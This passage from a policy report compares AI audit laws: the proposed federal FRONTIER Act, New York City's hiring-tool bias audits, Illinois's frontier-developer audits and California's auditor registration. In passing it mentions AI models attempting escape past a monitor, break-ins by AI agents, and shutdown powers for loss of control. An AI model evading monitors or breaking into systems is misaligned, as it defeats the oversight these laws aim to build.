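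This leaves a large gap between recommendations and emergency orders. If the IVO saw no immediate danger but found that the chatbot company's monitor missed 40% of escape attempts, the Secretary could not use an emergency order to make the company fix the monitor. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier. Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

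The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans. But if the Secretary misjudged a danger or gave in to pressure from a company, no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk.

Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. This protection is much stronger than the limited protection that Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors who follow good practice. Careful auditing would depend heavily on how well the Under Secretary supervised the IVOs. The GAO would report every year on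 whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the AI industry.

### Who may write stricter rules?

The text introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one has no time limit. The bill does not define "new", so courts might have to decide whether the ban covers state laws passed before the federal one, such as Illinois's audit requirement. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

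Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that businesses need one standard in all 50 states and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate is also weak evidence for this bill, which would override only a few kinds of rules for frontier developers.

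Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, opposes broad pre-emption. Objecting to a three-year ban, he told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more to a permanent ban. He does think the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

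Trahan's revisions would turn the federal rules into a minimum, so that stricter state laws survive. This is a better arrangement while nobody knows which audits work, because states could try tougher ones, but it would still cause disputes. If a state required one audit a year with full publication, and federal law required two with redactions, someone would have to decide which was stricter. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

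### Rival proposals and the next Congress

Some members of Congress want public bodies to do more of the testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed a more drastic system in which AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Government facilities would test high-risk systems in isolation before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Under either plan, the government would need far more testers than CAISI's budget could pay for.

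The FRONTIER Act has more bipartisan support than these plans usually attract. Its sponsors include Republicans and Democrats, and Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Hugging Face attack, another Democratic supporter, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing AI models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping only for a hearing in November.

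If the bill hasn't passed by the time a new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they may prefer a stricter bill to the compromise of 2026. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if every senator votes. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although the Accord he signed suggests that its audits might one day become law.

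## What audits have American states and cities required?

New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028. California has passed laws about who may audit AI but does not require any company to have an audit. New York City's scheme is the only one that has run long enough to have a record, which is poor.

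### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores CVs, to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most successful group, as AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains:

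impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose a Manhattan hospital uses the nurse-ranking tool, which selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

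Local Law 144 requires the hospital to publish its ratio of 0.75 but sets no pass mark, so the hospital may keep using the tool unchanged. Many readers will compare the ratio with 0.80, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The hospital would have reached 0.80 if the tool had selected three more women. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected nurse could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

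The ratio is a crude measure. Even if the tool gave men and women the same chance, a gap this large would appear about 5% of the time with this number of applicants. The calculation also ignores how well qualified the applicants were. It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could have perfect ratios and still penalize older or disabled nurses.

An employer can change the ratio by choosing which data to include. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let employers leave out certain historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose it. Suppose that in one three-month period the tool selected 20 of 50 men but only 5 of 50 women. Without those months, the totals are 60 of 150 men and 40 of 100 women. Both rates are 40%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1. A reader could learn from the summary that the employer had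 left out three months, but not what the ratio would have been with them.

The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), two employees of a company that makes audit software list data reliability and the choice of groups among the problems they met when automating these audits.

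### Why so few audits appeared

Few employers published anything. In September 2023, two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find the results of only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a more systematic search, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

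The other 373 employers in the student study did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use AI to hire, and others may use a tool that the law does not cover. But employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that is one of several criteria counts only if it carries more weight than any other or can overrule the rest. A hospital could give the ranking 40% of the weight and an interview 45%, and conclude, without having to tell anyone, that it needs no audit.

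Someone who finds no audit on the hospital's website therefore can't tell whether the hospital uses no AI, uses an exempt tool or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance*, named after this problem, concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Employers' discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits in the student study reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may be that fair, but an employer whose tool scored 0.60 has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply, because publishing the ratio would help rejected applicants sue. Fines for not publishing start at $500 and rise to $1,500 a day. A year at the top rate would cost almost $550,000, but the employer would pay only if the city noticed the violation.

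The city rarely detected violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team also examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

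According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Inspectors most need to find these employers, but they cannot rely on complaints to do so, because applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

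Better inspections would help, but the city could also remove the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants. Employers that claim an exemption would have to give their reasons. A missing declaration would then be a violation that an inspector could spot in minutes. The EU takes a similar approach to providers that claim their systems are not high-risk.

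Columbia News Service found that some New York employers stopped using the tools in response. This may have spared applicants from biased software or returned the decisions to managers with the same biases.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

Illinois gives AI developers much less discretion over whether its audit rule applies to them. The state's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. A developer needs an audit if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total number of operations, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California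 nor New York State has a comparable audit requirement.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of developers that have filed. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

The main duties begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, when each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must then hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with these duties.

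Suppose the invented chatbot company promises in its framework to run a weapons test and hold a committee vote before every release. The auditor checks the records of the year's four releases and finds that the committee voted on one of them three days after customers got the model. The auditor must describe this failure, explain how it happened and recommend any needed improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the authority they need.

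This audit's weakness is that the company writes most of the rules. The Act requires a framework to explain how the company sets its danger thresholds but does not specify how strict they should be. If the chatbot company chose to hold back a model only if the model helped with more than half of all weapons requests, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework.

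The penalties may encourage companies to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so one that promises monthly tests and misses one faces a greater risk of a fine than one that promises and runs a single test a year.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act does not mention a right to run new tests on a model, so an auditor who doubted the weapons test might have to rely on the company's records of it.

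Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, but does not license them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat.

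Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it, so they may never see the evidence behind a worrying conclusion.

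Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough frontier audit to cost about the same amount, so a company that skipped its first audit might be little worse off financially, though its reputation could suffer.

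### Are there enough auditors?

Business groups argue that states are creating rules for a profession that barely exists. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the sponsor of California's SB 813 that audit methods still vary with the type of system, the risk and the purpose. It warned that if a state approved certain auditors now, it might favour methods that later turn out to be poor. A California Chamber of Commerce witness objected similarly to AB 1405, the state's bill to register auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

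Supporters reply that few firms would train frontier AI auditors without customers, and that a legal requirement guarantees some. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, compared AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' finances. The Illinois audit duty starts almost 18 months after the law was signed, which gives firms time to hire. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts in MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

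How serious the shortage is depends on what the audit involves. Stein and colleagues estimate that reviewing a company's governance documents takes one person 4 to 34 weeks. Reviewing six large developers each year would take 24 to 204 weeks of work, which fewer than five full-time staff could do. Even if an Illinois audit took five times as long, about 22 people would be enough, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred already worked full-time on outside safety assessments.

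Deep-access tests of models need many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that each test takes 10 to 100 people working for a month. The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in compulsory model tests, but not a strong argument against the Illinois audit.

Demand alone will not make the new auditors competent. New York City's law attracted firms selling bias audits, but their central task is simple division, and many employers never hired them. The Comptroller still found weaknesses in how the city reviewed those audits. Someone has to keep bad auditors out of the market. California has made this its first step, but Illinois has given nobody the job.

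### California's first tier: registration

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a compromise that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that a company must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which excludes most of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

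SB 53 relies heavily on companies' reports about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, provided that public bodies can check the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that can do this checking. One of the paper's co-authors has since joined Anthropic.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. Under the first, AB 1405, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would include a check on whether a developer follows SB 53, but probably not a test done only to learn whether a model can break into networks. An evaluator such as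 METR might therefore not have to register for much of its work.

To register, an auditor describes its services, lists its certifications and the laws it audits under, and supplies a written procedure. Mondaq's account of these requirements mentions no examination or minimum experience, so registration identifies an auditor without showing that it is competent. The Chamber of Commerce has a point, because some customers will probably take a state registration number in an advertisement as a mark of quality.

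The law does more about independence. An auditor cannot accept an audit if a financial or business interest would be expected to impair its judgement, and it cannot check its own earlier work. It also cannot assign anyone to the audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bans them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. On that wording, an auditor could apply for a job with the company days after signing a favourable report on it.

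The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit and ways to correct any faults, and the auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing can meet some of the requirements through the rules of their profession. This may help large accounting firms enter the market quickly, though an accounting licence is little evidence that its holder understands frontier models.

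### The second tier: independent verification organizations

The other law, SB 813, lets an auditor apply for a higher status, independent verification organization (IVO), which the state can grant if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire an IVO. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from clients. IVOs may charge clients market rates but cannot make payment depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

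The Business Software Alliance objects that applicants need no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent proof that their methods work. The agency could meet this objection, because the law lets it add such requirements when it writes the criteria.

SB 813 was originally much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its drafts. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if the model was certified at the time. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Lawmakers removed the commission on 24 August, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

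The final law offers companies a smaller legal benefit than the early draft did. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a criminal uses the invented chatbot to make a weapon and a victim sues the company. Under the early draft, the court would have assumed that a certified company had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, the company can offer its audit as one piece of evidence. The victim could presumably use the same audit if the auditor had warned about the thirty requests that got through and the company had ignored the warning.

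The wording covers any audit that follows an identified standard, so a company may not need an IVO to benefit from it. The Business Software Alliance objects that it is unclear which standards count as identified. It also fears that the risk of lawsuits will pressure companies to buy audits, and wants the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot be used to prove negligence. The first objection is sound, but this pressure is one of the few reasons the law gives a reluctant company to have an audit.

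On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward the state's own deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new dates.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
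| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors should therefore have about a year to register before the ban begins.

### What California may require next

According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the executive order also asked officials and outside experts to consider further measures: placing IVOs inside frontier developers, having IVOs verify the documents that developers publish under SB 53, requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

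Their report, dated 16 November 2026, recommends a compulsory system. The plan resembles the one proposed in *Regulatory Markets*, whose co-author Gillian Hadfield was one of the four expert advisers. The state would set safety standards, and licensed private organisations would turn them into tests and apply them. The main difference is that companies in a regulatory market choose their own regulator, whereas the report suggests that California consider assigning auditors itself.

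| | California law now | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks of frontier developers | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Status of IVOs | Optional designation | Licence that the state can revoke |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Possibly the state |
| What regulators receive | No audit findings as a matter of course | Unredacted findings |
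| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could also order a developer to stop a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court. Under the proposal, an IVO that found such a danger could take its evidence to officials able to act on it. Current California laws do not provide for this.

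Having the state assign auditors to companies has some support among auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters. State assignment would relieve that pressure only if auditors also had guaranteed access, and it would need safeguards against favouritism by officials.

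Giving officials unredacted findings would correct the weakness in the Illinois law, under which officials may see only what the company leaves in. But a state agency's files would then contain descriptions of dangerous abilities and valuable trade secrets, and a thief who could not break into a well-defended AI company might try the agency instead. California could reduce this risk by having officials read the most sensitive findings on the IVO's or developer's premises. Illinois lets developers impose a similar requirement on auditors.

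The shortage of auditors is a more serious objection here than in Illinois, because the proposal calls for testing throughout a model's life. California could begin with yearly checks of SB 53 compliance and add model tests as IVOs prove they can do them. This would delay the most useful part of the scheme, but if California rushed, it might license auditors who miss the dangers.

The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. This would probably raise little. If six companies each bought a $1 million audit every year, a 10% surcharge would raise $600,000 a year. It would also make it more expensive for companies to buy more auditing than the law required.

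The recommendations are not binding, and they had led to no legislation by early December 2026 because California's legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to work on 7 December. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but the statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory audits. Congress could block some of these rules if it passed the pre-emption clause in the FRONTIER Act.

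### The three places compared

The table compares the laws already passed, including those whose main duties have not yet begun.

| | New York City | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An employer uses a covered hiring tool | A developer exceeds 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | None, because audits are voluntary |
| Auditor | Independent, with no licence | Competent and independent, with no licence | Registered from 2029; IVO status is optional |
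| Access | The rules leave it to the auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | No general right of access under SB 813 |
| Publication | A summary with impact ratios | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | IVOs report yearly on their methods, but need not publish clients' audits |
| Sanction | Fines of $500 to $1,500 for the employer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer | Auditors can lose their registration or IVO status |

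New York City and Illinois penalize the company that needs the audit, while California's new laws penalize the auditor. A state could do both, since there is little use in requiring audits that anyone can carry out or in registering auditors whom nobody hires.

The laws also cover different harms, and together they can still leave some faults uncorrected. Suppose the chatbot company's model gives lower scores to nurses who have taken career breaks, and the Manhattan hospital's impact ratio for women falls to 0.75 as a result. The hospital publishes the ratio, as New York City requires, but the city's law does not apply to the chatbot company. In Illinois an auditor examines that company every year, but the Act covers catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. In California the company could choose whether to pay for an audit that looked for the fault. The hospital, the recruitment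 firm and the chatbot company could therefore obey all these audit laws while the model continued to give the nurses lower scores.
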